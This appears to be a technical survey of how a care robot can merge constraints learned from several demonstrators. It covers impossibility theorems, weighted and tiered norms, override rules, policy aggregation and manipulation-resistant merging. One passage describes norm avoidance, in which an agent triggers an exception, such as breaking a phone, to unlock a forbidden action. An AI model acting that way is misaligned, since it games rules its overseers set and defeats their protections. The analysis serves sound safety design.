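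No rule satisfies all six conditions. Dietrich and List consider independence and the last condition the easiest to question, but they prove that a rule that accepts every profile can prevent manipulation only if it satisfies both.

They still favour the median in many cases. A person with an extreme view cannot move the median further by exaggerating, and the median becomes more accurate as the group grows if people's estimates tend to be reasonable and their errors have no hidden common cause. It is also consistent when, for any two people, one gives values at least as high as the other's on every variable. For safety limits, this would hold if people who set a lower limit on one quantity also set lower limits on all the others.

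Dietrich and List mention that another quantile can work better than the median when people's errors lean in one direction. This applies to learned constraints because an inference method often sets a person's speed limit too low, at the highest speed observed rather than the highest the person would allow. If the demonstrations are all evidence about a single safe limit, the robot might use a value above the median to correct for this. The designer would need to know the size of the bias, since correcting too much would make the robot unsafe.

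### Should the agent's objective be uncertain?

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) draws a broader lesson from impossibility theorems, starting with those in population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people at different levels of wellbeing. Philosophers have found sets of plausible principles that together rank outcomes in a cycle. Each principle requires one outcome to be at least as good as the next, until the last principle ranks the final outcome against the first in a way that contradicts the others. An AI system that ranks all outcomes in a single order must violate at least one of the principles.

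Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from people doesn't solve this, because people's choices between pairs of outcomes reflect the same conflicting principles. In his view, high-stakes systems should instead have uncertain objectives. One way is to use a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. Another is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings.

Eckersley proves a minimum amount of uncertainty for both partial orders and probabilities over complete rankings. In a partial order, at least two comparisons in the cycle must stay unresolved, because if only one were unresolved, the others would settle it. With probabilities, some principle in a cycle of n must have at least a 1/n chance of being violated. This is because every complete ranking violates at least one of the n principles, so their chances of being violated must add up to at least 1.

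The supermajority threshold comes from the same arithmetic. Each person in the night check rejects at least one of the m prohibitions, so at least 1/m of the people must reject the same prohibition. In version 2, exactly one third of them reject each prohibition.

Eckersley thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, because it assumes that we cannot compare the strength of different people's preferences and that people need an incentive to be honest. An AI system might avoid both assumptions. But this helps little with learned hard constraints, since a permitted set doesn't show how strongly a person objects to anything outside it.

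*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes an argument similar to Eckersley's. It holds that an AI system has to represent uncertainty to defer to humans, and that shutdown commands should take strict priority over every other task. A designer could give the most serious prohibitions the same kind of priority, though people would still have to agree on which prohibitions are the most serious.

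However, an uncertain agent still has to choose an action, and combining its possible objectives raises the same problem as combining people's constraints. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) treats competing ethical theories as voters whose influence depends on how likely each theory is to be right. Arrow's theorem then implies that any voting system that doesn't use chance must let one theory decide every outcome, sometimes choose an option that every theory considers worse than another, or let the choice between two options depend on a third. According to the paper, voting systems that use chance also have serious problems.

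Probabilities over rankings also suit witnesses better than people making claims of their own. If Ada, Ben and Cleo are patients speaking for themselves, the robot may know exactly what each forbids, and giving each prohibition a two-thirds chance of being correct would misrepresent the problem. A partial order describes it better because the robot can leave the three methods unranked without doubting anyone's objection.

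## Acting when almost nothing is permitted

Leaving options unranked may describe a disagreement well, but the robot still has to choose what to do, and merging doesn't always help it choose. IC2 can shrink the merged set to a single useless behaviour, and a set that works on most nights can fail on a night when, for example, the phone line is down. A designer can respond by attaching a penalty to breaking constraints, by overriding some of them, by dropping the requirement of one set for everyone, or by having the robot wait and ask.

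### Turning constraints into costs

The mildest change is to keep every constraint but attach a cost to breaking it. In a weighted constraint satisfaction problem, each constraint assigns a cost to each behaviour, which is zero if the behaviour respects the constraint. A program then looks for the behaviour with the lowest total. The designer also sets a ceiling k, and no behaviour whose total reaches k is allowed:

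total cost of x = min(k, c₁(x) + c₂(x) + … + cₙ(x))

A constraint with cost k is therefore hard, and the others are soft.

In version 2 of the night check, two people forbid each method. Suppose the penalty for breaking one person's ban is 1 for the phone, 2 for entering and 5 for the camera. The total penalties are then 2 for phoning, 4 for entering and 10 for using the camera. The robot phones, and if the line is down it enters. With a ceiling of k = 10, it may not use the camera at all. But the same ceiling would rule out the phone if ten people mildly objected to it.

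### Duties that last

A single cost for each behaviour doesn't suit a continuing duty, such as keeping a floor clean. In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) give each norm a weight and write it in linear temporal logic, which can express that something holds at every future step, at some future step, or until something else happens.

Earlier planners that used this logic looked for the policy most likely to satisfy every norm. When the norms conflict, that probability is zero for all policies, so the planner cannot tell a good policy from a terrible one. Kasenberg and Scheutz instead let the agent suspend a norm for one step at a time and pay for it:

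violation cost = Σ over steps t of γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

The discount factor γ is below 1, so later violations count for less and the sum stays finite.

To plan, the program converts each norm into an automaton, a simple machine whose state records what matters to that norm in the agent's history. If the agent suspends the norm at some step, the automaton skips that step. The program combines the automata with the Markov decision process and finds the regions where the agent could stay forever without breaking any norm it hasn't suspended. It then computes the way to reach such a region and remain there with the lowest penalty. As the agent acts, the program also reconsiders which past steps to count as suspended.

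Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a simulated vacuum cleaner in two rooms, with a person who wandered between them. The vacuum cleaner's norms, with their weights, were to keep the rooms clean (1), not interrupt someone who is talking (5), avoid damage to itself (200) and not let anyone get injured (40,000). The discount factor was 0.99.

| Situation | What the robot did | Cost | Rejected option | Cost |
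|---|---|---|---|---|
| A puddle that would damage the robot but dries in three steps | waited | 2.97 | vacuum it | 200 |
| Broken glass, with no way to warn the person | vacuumed it, despite the damage | 200 | leave it for even one step | at least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, with the person on the phone in the other room | interrupted to warn them, then left the glass | 103.96 | vacuum it | 200 |

The 5,001 is 1 for the dirty floor plus 40,000 times the 12.5% chance that the person walks in. In the last row, 3.96 comes from the 80% chance that the person is still on the phone one step later. The other 100 is the penalty for never cleaning up the glass, since 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99).

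These are sensible choices, and the robot can explain them by naming the norms it suspended. However, the computation grows exponentially with the number of norms. With 20 norms, the agent has more than a million (2²⁰) ways to keep or suspend them at every step. A designer who learns constraints from many demonstrators would have to combine the duplicates first.

The penalty also depends on how long a violation lasts, though Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that real moral norms probably don't work this way. Filming a patient for ten seconds may do as much harm as filming for an hour.

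### When small violations outweigh a grave one

Suppose a robot serves 401 people, and each contributes a minor duty of weight 1. The robot can either neglect all 401 duties forever or injure someone once, now. The penalty for neglecting one duty forever is 100, so the penalty for neglecting all of them is 40,100. The penalty for the injury is 40,000, so the robot injures the person. None of the weights looks unreasonable by itself, and a larger weight for injury would only raise the number of minor duties needed to outweigh it.

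Discounting makes this worse, because an injury about 530 steps in the future counts for less than 200, so the robot would accept it to avoid damage to itself now. Kasenberg and Scheutz call discounting future wrongs debatable, but they use it because they need some way to compare policies that violate norms endlessly.

Ranked tiers prevent this kind of trade. The robot first compares its options on grave violations alone, and considers minor violations only to break ties.

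| Option | Grave violations | Minor duties neglected for ever | Weighted cost | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injure one person | 1 | 0 | 40,000 | weights |
| Neglect the minor duties | 0 | 401 | 40,100 | ranked tiers |

With tiers, the robot would still neglect the minor duties if there were 401 million of them.

*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses tiers to keep norms separate from rewards. The agent learns to estimate each action's future reward and future violations separately. It keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and picks the most rewarding of them. In one example, a self-driving taxi can stop in the road for a customer, for a reward of 100 and one violation, or drive on to a parking space at the speed limit, for a reward of 60 and no violation. The taxi drives on, but it would have stopped in the road if the designer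 had instead subtracted a penalty of less than 40 for the violation.

Strict tiers have the opposite fault. If avoiding injury ranks above everything else, a one-in-a-billion difference in injury risk decides the choice, whatever the effects on lower tiers. A robot could refuse to enter any room for that reason. Alcaraz describes a softer version from earlier work by Neufeld, in which all actions with expected violations below a set limit count as equally good. If every action exceeds the limit, the agent takes the one with the fewest expected violations.

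Small risks accumulate, so the designer should set the limit for the robot's whole period of service. If the robot accepts a one in 10,000 chance of injuring the patient each night, the chance of at least one injury in ten years is about 31%.

Some trades between tiers may also be right. Alcaraz mentions that weights, unlike a ranking, let many light violations outweigh a single serious one. Waking a whole ward every night might well be worse than briefly filming one corridor. Tiers are easiest to defend when the top one contains only harms that no number of inconveniences could justify.

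### Learning the weights from behaviour

A designer who prefers weights can infer them from how a demonstrator behaves when norms conflict, as Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018) do in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*. Their algorithm starts with a list of candidate norms and adjusts the weights to bring a policy that favours low violation costs as close as possible to the demonstrator's, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

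In the test, the demonstrator started in the bottom left corner of a 3×3 grid and wanted to spend time in the top left cell (the good cell) while avoiding the cell in between (the bad cell). The best route depends on w₂/w₁, the weight of avoiding the bad cell divided by the weight of being in the good one. Below about 1.82, the demonstrator walks straight through the bad cell. Between about 1.82 and 9.5, the best route runs through the centre, and between 9.5 and 14 it runs along the far side. Above 14, the demonstrator gives up on the good cell.

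Kasenberg and Scheutz took one example from each range and added two false norms to the list as distractions. In the first three examples, the algorithm put almost no weight on the false norms and reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the fourth, it gave some weight to a false norm against being in the good cell, and its policy was wrong in places.

The weights were less accurate than the policies. In the first example, the two true weights were equal, but the algorithm gave the good cell twice as much weight as the bad one. Both sets of weights produce the same route on this grid, but they might produce different routes in another building.

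The algorithm also makes each person's weights add up to 1, because multiplying them all by the same number wouldn't change the behaviour. So the weights can show that Ada minds the camera more than the phone, but not that she minds the camera more than Ben does. If the robot adds up weights across people, it treats each person's constraints as equally important in total.

### Overriding constraints by rule

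Designers who distrust numbers can use rules to decide which constraints to set aside. In *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring*, Joyce (2020) draws a graph with a point for each norm and a line between any two that conflict. A program colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour, which means that norms of the same colour are compatible. The agent keeps the norms of the best colour, plus any other norm compatible with them.

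The best colour might be the one with the most norms, or the one whose norms most often take priority over conflicting norms. Joyce considers three traditional legal priorities: newer norms over older ones, norms from a higher authority over those from a lower one, and specific norms over general ones. Specificity seems the most useful for learned constraints, since a narrow rule such as "use the camera if the patient has fallen" is probably an exception to "never use the camera". Recency makes little sense between people, because it would favour the person the robot watched last.

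Joyce also proposes curtailing the weaker norm instead of dropping it, so that it applies whenever the agent can't follow the stronger one. If Ada's constraints in version 2 take priority over Ben's, and Ben's over Cleo's, the robot phones. If the phone isn't working, it enters, and if the door is also locked, it uses the camera. Someone still has to set the order of priority.

In tests with 16 norms and random conflicts, keeping the norms that shared the most common colour preserved about as many as an earlier method that searched for the largest compatible group. But the graph shows only conflicts between pairs. In version 1, no two people's norms conflict, so the graph has no lines and every norm gets the same colour. The robot therefore keeps all three bans and can do nothing.

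*The Jiminy Advisor* (2018) instead gives each stakeholder, such as a family, a manufacturer or the legal system, a software representative that can present arguments about the current situation. According to Alcaraz, the system first checks whether these arguments settle the matter. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms and knowledge and tries again. If that also fails, it uses a rule, which can depend on the situation, to decide whose view prevails.

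Alcaraz's own system uses such arguments to decide whether a norm applies. For example, stopping in the road is forbidden, but the taxi company argues that taxis are an exception. The police argue that the exception lapses when there is a parking space nearby, so the ban applies again. One relevant argument can therefore change the result no matter how many people oppose it. If Ben avoids the camera only because the picture is poor in the dark, someone could answer that the new camera has night vision.

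Demonstrations don't contain arguments, so people have to supply the arguments or a program has to extract them from other data. Alcaraz notes that stakeholders may withhold information that others could use against them. Exceptions also give an agent an incentive to trigger them, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. For example, a robot that may film only when the phone is broken has a reason to break the phone.

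### Overriding only where the conflict occurs

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, define a conflict for one state at a time. Let ARᵢ(s) be the set of actions that source i accepts in state s. A conflict exists in s if

AR₁(s) ∩ AR₂(s) ∩ … ∩ ARₘ(s) = ∅

In that case, the architecture makes at least one action acceptable by adding rules that override some of the norms in s. The agent then takes the most valuable acceptable action. In all other states, every norm stays in force.

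This architecture suits conflicts that depend on the situation, like the earlier one in which the conditions for all three bans were met on only one night in eight. A merging operator that ignored the conditions would weaken someone's ban every night, while this architecture would do so only when the bans clash.

The definition doesn't cover a permitted set that contains only one useless action, because that set isn't empty. As a remedy, Sileno and Zurek mention allowing an override when the value of the remaining actions falls below a minimum. They also point out that the default matters. The agent starts with many options if everything is acceptable unless a norm forbids it, but with few if only explicitly permitted or required actions are acceptable. Under the second default, gaps in the demonstrations become prohibitions.

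The paper is a conceptual sketch without experiments, and it leaves open which override to choose. In version 1, overriding any one of the three bans would be enough. Sileno and Zurek would use values to choose, for example by requiring that an override prevent enough harm, but people who disagree about the camera may also disagree about which harms count.

### Giving up on a single set

The robot may not need one answer for everyone. If Ada, Ben and Cleo are patients in separate rooms, it can phone Ada, enter Ben's room and use the camera in Cleo's, and version 2 causes no conflict. Applying each person's constraints only where they affect that person also permits more behaviours. If 40 residents each independently forbid 5% of behaviours, enforcing all their constraints everywhere leaves about 13% permitted. If only three of them are affected by what the robot does in a given room, about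 86% remain permitted there.

Applying only the constraints of the people present differs from learning a separate constraint set for each type of person. It fails when people share a room, and it needs a rule for who counts as affected. If Ben objects to the robot filming anyone, he may feel affected when it films in Cleo's room, even though she accepts it.

Another option is to combine people's goals for the robot's long-run behaviour. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) assume that each person has a reward function and look for a policy that is fair to all of them. They don't simply add up the rewards, because behaviour doesn't reveal their scale. Doubling one person's rewards leaves that person's best policy unchanged but can change which policy has the highest total.

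Their solution is to rank policies by volume. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. All the possible descriptions form a polytope, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the polytope's volume taken up by policies the person likes no better than that one. Doubling the person's rewards does not change this share.

For version 1, this analysis covers only schedules that use one method each night. Each schedule is a point in a triangle, given by the shares of nights spent entering, filming and phoning. Ada wants as little entering as possible, Ben as little filming and Cleo as little phoning. If the robot uses each method on a third of the nights, each person prefers this to 4/9 of all schedules, or about 44%. No schedule is better for all three, because every schedule uses some method on at least a third of the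 nights.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always reaches at least 1/e, or about 37%, for everyone, however many people there are. The policy at the polytope's centre of mass achieves this, but it doesn't depend on what people want, so the paper's algorithm searches for the highest percentage that a policy can reach for everyone.

They also adapt the proportional veto, under which a group with x% of the people can block x% of the policies. If Ada went first, she could strike out her least favorite third of the triangle, which contains every schedule that enters on more than about 42% of nights. Ben and Cleo would then strike out equal areas of what remained. If the agent instead keeps every prohibition, each person can veto any share of the policies.

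In simulations, a robot had to inspect five warehouses, one at a time, on behalf of people who cared about different warehouses and expressed their rewards on different scales. The table gives the Gini index, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone does equally well.

| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.20 |
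| Worst-off person first | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Most approvals, if people approve their top 10% of policies | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Borda, the highest total of everyone's ranks | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Highest percentage that everyone can reach | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The first two rules did badly because they depend on the reward scales, and maximizing total reward nearly left one person's preferences out. Some of the volume-based rules require heavy computation. Finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard if people approve only their top few per cent, though integer programming handled the cases in the simulations.

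Policy aggregation is a problem for hard constraints because it divides violations among people. In version 1, the fair schedule breaks each patient's ban one night in three. That is reasonable if the bans concern noise, since three patients might well agree to take turns. But if Ben objects to being filmed at all, the robot wrongs him the first time it switches on the camera, and obeying his ban on the other nights doesn't undo that.

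### Aggregating or negotiating

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue against making people's combined preferences the target of alignment. They begin with the best-known argument in favour, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that each person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The system's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

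U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumptions because people can't compare some options, so no single utility function describes a person's preferences, and because comparing utilities between people requires a further moral argument. They add that optimising the preferences of all humanity would be computationally intractable, and that no developer has an incentive to build a system that treats everyone impartially.

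They propose that the people affected by an AI system negotiate norms for its particular role. The norms can give a veto to someone with a strong claim, as copyright holders might have over the use of their work, or extra weight to the people a harm affects most. A ward might agree that the robot phones first, enters if nobody answers, and never films a sleeping patient. A merging operator would not produce this rule from three lists of bans, because the rule depends on an order of events that nobody demonstrated.

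Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that if people fail to agree, a system could follow norms they would hypothetically agree on, or each party could use a separate system where this does little harm to others. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on one scale for ranking every outcome.

Defenders of aggregation have some good replies. Alamdari and colleagues avoid comparing utilities between people by using only each person's own ranking of policies. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works on representing disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) accept that aggregation can be useful when a system must choose one action, as a robot outside a patient's door must. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also allow aggregation as part of a decision procedure, provided nobody mistakes its output for the standard of what is right.

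The objections about computation and politics concern one system that serves all of humanity, so they are weaker against a robot on one ward. The objection about comparing people still applies in full. Wu and Bodhwani also warn that an accurate average can hide errors about groups. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group favour an option, a model that swaps the two figures still predicts the overall support of 50% perfectly, but badly misrepresents both groups.

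On a ward, staff and patients can negotiate in advance about the conflicts they foresee, and the robot can use a merging operator for the rest.

### Waiting

Waiting can be unsafe even though it breaks no prohibition. Sileno and Zurek point out that inaction is also a decision. In the night check, doing nothing is the only behaviour that μ excludes, and a patient who has collapsed may die while the robot stands outside.

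The vacuum cleaner's two hazards show when waiting is worthwhile. The puddle dries by itself, so waiting three steps does almost no harm. The glass stays where it is while a person walks around, and waiting one step does 25 times as much harm as cleaning it up. A robot should therefore predict what is likely to happen during the delay, which requires a model of the situation as well as a list of constraints.

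Discounting can also make a robot wait forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, permanently neglecting a duty of weight 1 carries a total penalty of 100. If every way of checking on the patient breaks a prohibition of weight 101, the robot never checks. The designer can prevent this by writing a deadline into μ. For instance, the robot might try to reach a nurse until two o'clock and then use the best-ranked available method.

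### Which question to ask

Sileno and Zurek expect that when priorities and overriding rules fail, the system will generally ask a human. A robot can't ask everyone about everything, so it needs to find the question most likely to end the conflict. It can look for that question in the minimal correction sets, because removing any one of these sets resolves every conflict.

In version 1, the robot should ask about the ban it is least sure of, since one "I don't actually mind" is enough.

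Version 2 requires two such answers, both about the same method. Each of the six bans appears in four of the eight minimal conflicting sets, so they look equally important at first. If Ada withdraws her ban on entering, the four remaining conflicting sets all contain Cleo's ban on entering, so the robot should ask Cleo next. If it asked Ada about the camera instead and she withdrew that ban too, two conflicting sets would remain and the robot would still be stuck.

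The choice of method depends on how reliable the inferred bans are. The evidence for the bans on entering was weak, because people would rarely have entered anyway. Suppose the robot puts the chance of error at 40% for Ada's ban on entering, 50% for Cleo's, and 10% for each of the other four bans. If the errors are independent, the chance that both bans on entering are mistaken is 20%, compared with 1% each for the camera and phone bans. So the robot should ask about entering. It should start with Ada, because she is more likely to confirm her ban, and if she does, it need not disturb Cleo.

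If all six bans are real, the robot needs to ask a different kind of question. It could ask Ada, for example, "If the phone is out of order and I have to check, should I come in or use the camera?" Her permitted set doesn't contain the answer, because it doesn't rank the behaviours she rejects. If Ada and Cleo both name entering as their second choice, the robot has a good reason to enter, and Ben already accepts entering.

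Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest, but have not tested, a similar way to learn weights, in which an agent invents new dilemmas and asks people what they would do. On their grid, any ratio from 1.82 to 9.5 leads to the same route, so more demonstrations there would add no information about the ratio. Asking about a grid where the best route changes at a ratio of 4 would narrow the range.

### Constraints the robot should never relax

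Every method in this section weakens some constraint, so a designer has to decide which ones to exempt. Alcaraz lets a human operator switch norms on or off while the agent is working, which helps when the operator can assess the situation better than the software can. But an intruder could do the same, so Alcaraz suggests a second group of norms that neither an operator nor an intruder can switch off.

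Protecting a norm from being switched off doesn't ensure that the agent obeys it. If every available action violates a norm, Alcaraz's agent still picks an action. For a stronger guarantee, the designer can put the constraint into μ, where no merging operator can override it.

The list of protected constraints has to be short. If the designer protects only the ban on filming, the robot can still enter or phone. If the designer protects all three bans in version 1, μ becomes impossible to satisfy, and IC1 no longer guarantees a result. A program should check in advance that, in every situation the robot might meet, at least one behaviour satisfies all the protected constraints. If none does, the designer can add one that does, such as calling a nurse.

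Good candidates for μ are constraints against grave or irreversible harm, and those where a single breach does all the damage. A constraint should not qualify merely because the robot inferred it with high confidence. Ada's supposed ban on entering may only reflect a habit of phoning, and once it is in μ, nobody else's objections could outweigh it, so Ada should at least confirm it first.

Demonstrations can't show who should draw up the list. The law decides part of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the people affected negotiate the rest, and they warn that developers who choose alone may impose their own values on everyone else. Sileno and Zurek draw on two ethical traditions that also support considering the people affected. Discourse ethics requires a group to consider those who would suffer from its rules, and care ethics requires specific protection for the vulnerable. If Ada,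 Ben and Cleo are nurses, the patient has contributed no demonstrations, so the designer should ask the patient, or someone entitled to speak for the patient, before merging any constraints.

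## Testing a merged constraint set before relying on it

Even after a designer has settled μ and picked an operator, the merged set can depend on an accident, such as who was on shift while the robot was learning. A program can check for this by changing the input slightly, merging again and comparing the results. In the five-person case, three people accept only entering (100) and two accept only the camera and phone together (011). The sum operator with the Hamming distance permits only 100.

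### Leave one person out

If the robot had never watched one of the three people with 100, two people would remain on each side. The strings 100 and 011 differ on every feature, so any behaviour's distances from them add up to 3. Every behaviour's total would then be 2 × 3 = 6, and all seven would tie. If the robot had instead missed one of the two people with 011, 100 would still win, with a total of 3 against 5 for the runners-up.

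| Operator | All five people | Without one of the three | Without one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100 | all seven | 100 |
| Leximax | 110, 101 | 010, 001, 110, 101, 111 | 110, 101 |
| Sum with drastic distance | 100 | 100, 011 | 100 |
| Quota of two | 100, 011 | 100, 011 | 100 |

Sum with the drastic distance fails less badly than ordinary sum when the vote is tied. It allows only the two behaviours that somebody accepts, while ordinary sum also allows five that nobody accepts.

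A change like this doesn't prove that the original result was wrong, since a three-to-two split is close. But the designer can use it to decide whose constraints to check first. If the robot mistook a habit for a prohibition for any one of the three people, its instruction to enter is no longer justified.

For larger groups, resampling gives a finer measure. The program draws as many people as there are in the profile, allowing repeats, merges their constraints, and does this many times. Here 100 wins whenever at least three of the five draws come from the three:

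P = Σ (from k = 3 to 5) C(5, k) · 0.6ᵏ · 0.4⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.68

With 60 people against 40, the same calculation gives about 97%. Resampling makes most sense for witnesses, who stand in for others the robot might have watched. It makes less sense if the five people are the only residents of the house, because they don't stand in for anyone else.

### Add copies

Suppose two more people join who accept only 011. The total for 100 rises to 4 × 3 = 12, while the total for 011 stays at 3 × 3 = 9. The next-lowest total is 10, so 011 wins. With only one newcomer, all seven behaviours would tie.

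A majority operator should respond that way to two real people, but the response is a serious error if the program has counted two people twice, perhaps because they logged in under different names or because a clustering method split their nights between two types. A designer can add copies on purpose to find out how many false entries it would take to reverse the result.

The number of people affects leximax's result here. With the two newcomers, leximax drops 110 and 101 and permits 010, 001 and 111. All five have a largest distance of 2, so leximax compares how many people are at that distance. That number is now four for 110 and 101, and still three for 010, 001 and 111.

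A program can also test a merging method by copying every person's entry. If each of the five people appears twice, the disagreement is the same, and any method that satisfies IC1, IC5 and IC6 must return the same result. A fixed quota fails this test. A quota of three permits only 100 for the original five, but for the ten entries it also permits 011, because 011 now has four supporters. Everaere and colleagues explain that under a fixed quota, copying people can loosen the result but never tighten it. A quota of one half still permits only 100 for the ten entries.

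### Split a feature

Suppose an engineer replaces the feature "camera" with "video" and "audio", which always switch on together. The robot can do exactly what it could before, but a difference over the camera now counts twice.

| Behaviour | Distances before (each of the three, each of the two) | Distances after |
|---|---|---|
| enter | 0, 3 | 0, 4 |
| camera | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |
| phone | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
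| enter and camera | 1, 2 | 2, 2 |
| enter and phone | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| camera and phone | 3, 0 | 4, 0 |
| all three | 2, 1 | 3, 1 |

The way someone wrote a list changed the robot's options. Before the split, leximax permitted entering with the camera and entering with the phone. Afterwards, it permitted entering with the camera and using the phone alone, because only these kept everyone within a distance of 2.

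Entering still has the lowest total under sum, at 8, and the next best option has 9. Duplicate features can change sum's result in other cases, but never when it uses the drastic distance.

The engineer also has to add "video and audio match" to μ. Without this constraint, leximax permits six strings, four of which the device can't carry out.

When two features always have the same value, the program can merge them and run the operator again. If they match only most of the time, the designer has to decide whether to count both, based on what the features mean. For example, recording a patient's voice may be a further intrusion on top of filming, in which case counting both is right.

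### Demonstrators who want to change the result

The tests so far look for accidents, but people may also influence the result deliberately. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2004), in *On Merging Strategy-Proofness*, call an operator strategy-proof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting what they accept. If K is a person's true permitted set, K′ a false one, E everybody else's sets and i a measure of the person's satisfaction, there must be no case in which

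i(K, Δμ(E ⊔ {K′})) > i(K, Δμ(E ⊔ {K}))

The definition assumes that the person knows everyone else's sets and the merging rule. It also requires choosing i from the three measures used earlier: whether the merged set contains anything the person accepts, whether it contains only things the person accepts, and what share of it the person accepts.

In one example, Marie, Alain and Pierre are planning an evening. Pierre wants the restaurant and no film. Marie accepts any plan without the restaurant. Alain accepts any plan except staying at home. The group merges these constraints by choosing the plans with the smallest sum of Hamming distances to what each person accepts.

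| Plan | Marie (honest) | Marie (lying) | Alain | Pierre | Total if Marie is honest | Total if she lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay at home | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| restaurant only | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| film only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

If Marie is honest, the group goes to the restaurant. If she hides her willingness to stay at home and claims that she would accept only the film, she gains, because three plans then tie and one of them suits her.

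Leximax is easier to manipulate than sum. Suppose one person accepts only 001, another accepts only 111, and there is no fixed requirement. Leximax permits 011 and 101. If the first person claims to accept only 000, it permits every string except 000 and 111, including the 001 they wanted. Everaere and colleagues explain that an operator designed to keep the result close to everyone has to respond to each person's report, so one false report changes the result more. Reports from people outside the majority, honest or not, often have no effect on a majority operator's result.

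Several restrictions make manipulation impossible:

| Operator | Can a person gain by lying? | When lying stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Sum with Hamming distance | yes, even with two people | if the liar really accepts only one behaviour, or, on the first two measures, if there are two people and no μ |
| Leximax with Hamming distance | yes, even with two people who each accept one behaviour and no μ | only on the "nothing else" measure, and only if all three of these conditions hold |
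| Leximin with Hamming distance | yes | if everyone accepts only one behaviour, or, on the first two measures, if there are two people and no μ |
| Sum with drastic distance | no | always |
| Quota | no | always |

Everyone in the five-person case accepts exactly one behaviour, so nobody can gain by lying under sum. Nobody can gain under leximax either, because no one person can bring 100 or 011 back into the result by lying.

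These guarantees cover one person who files one false report. They don't stop someone from enrolling under two extra names, which is the copying problem again. The 2004 paper leaves groups that coordinate their false reports to later work.

If the merging operator counts rules, people can also influence the result by how they word them. For example, when the operator keeps the largest consistent group of rules, Pierre gets exactly his plan if he lists "no film" and "restaurant" as two rules, but "the film only" becomes equally good if he writes them as one sentence. If a robot learns rules from text and merges them this way, whoever writes the longest list could have the most influence.

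Everaere and colleagues compare their results with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory. Under that theorem, any voting rule that always picks a single winner and allows at least three options to win is either a dictatorship or open to manipulation. Merging can sometimes avoid this conclusion because each person only divides behaviours into accepted and rejected, and the result may contain several behaviours. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation*, proved a similar impossibility for voting on connected questions, where independence is part of what protects against manipulation.

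### Lying by acting differently

Marie could just state a false preference, but a demonstrator has to act it out, which takes effort and may harm the patient. If Ben wants the robot to infer that he forbids phoning, he has to stop phoning, even on nights when a call would have been the best choice.

Demonstrators can also pretend to be stricter much more easily than they can pretend to be more permissive, because they only have to avoid something rather than do something they object to. Everaere and colleagues prove that claiming to accept more than one really does never helps under any distance-based operator. The only lies that can work are therefore fairly easy to act out.

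The simplest lie is hard to recognise. For sum and the first two measures of satisfaction, if any lie works, then so does claiming to accept just one of the behaviours the person really accepts. In demonstrations, that means doing the same acceptable thing every night. A person with a strong habit would produce the same record as a manipulator, and the robot would infer the same false prohibitions from both. A designer therefore has to deal with these false prohibitions even if everyone is honest.

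The same result provides a test. For each person, the program replaces the inferred set with just one of its behaviours, merges again, and notes whether that person would be better off. It repeats this for every behaviour in the set. With 100 people who each accept 50 behaviours, this takes 5,000 merges. The designer can then look more closely at the people who could gain.

Old records also help, because a person who starts avoiding the phone after learning what the robot is for can't erase the nights when they used it. Avoiding a behaviour for show may have no effect if the model already predicted that the person would avoid it.

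### How much computation merging takes

The night check has eight strings, so a program can score them all. With 20 features and 100 people who each accept one string, it would compute about 105 million distances, which is still easy. With 60 features there are more than 10¹⁸ strings, too many to list, so the program needs a satisfiability solver, which searches for a string that meets a set of logical conditions without trying every one.

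Complexity classes describe how many queries such a solver may have to process in the worst case. The task is to check whether everything the merged set permits has a given property, such as never filming a sleeping patient. The table follows Everaere and colleagues.

| Operator | Class | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | coBH(3) | a small fixed number of questions, however many people there are |
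| Sum with drastic distance | Θ₂ᵖ | a number that grows with the logarithm of the input |
| Leximin with Hamming distance | Δ₂ᵖ | a number that can grow as a power of the input size |
| Some operators based on maximal consistent subsets | at least as hard as Π₂ᵖ | a search within a search |

Sum with the drastic distance shows where the logarithm comes from. The program has to find the largest number of people who all accept a single behaviour that satisfies μ. It can first test whether at least half of the people accept one, then halve the remaining range with each query. For 1,000 people, that takes about ten queries. If the program finds that maximum in advance, each later check needs only one query. Most other distance-based operators fall into Θ₂ᵖ or Δ₂ᵖ.

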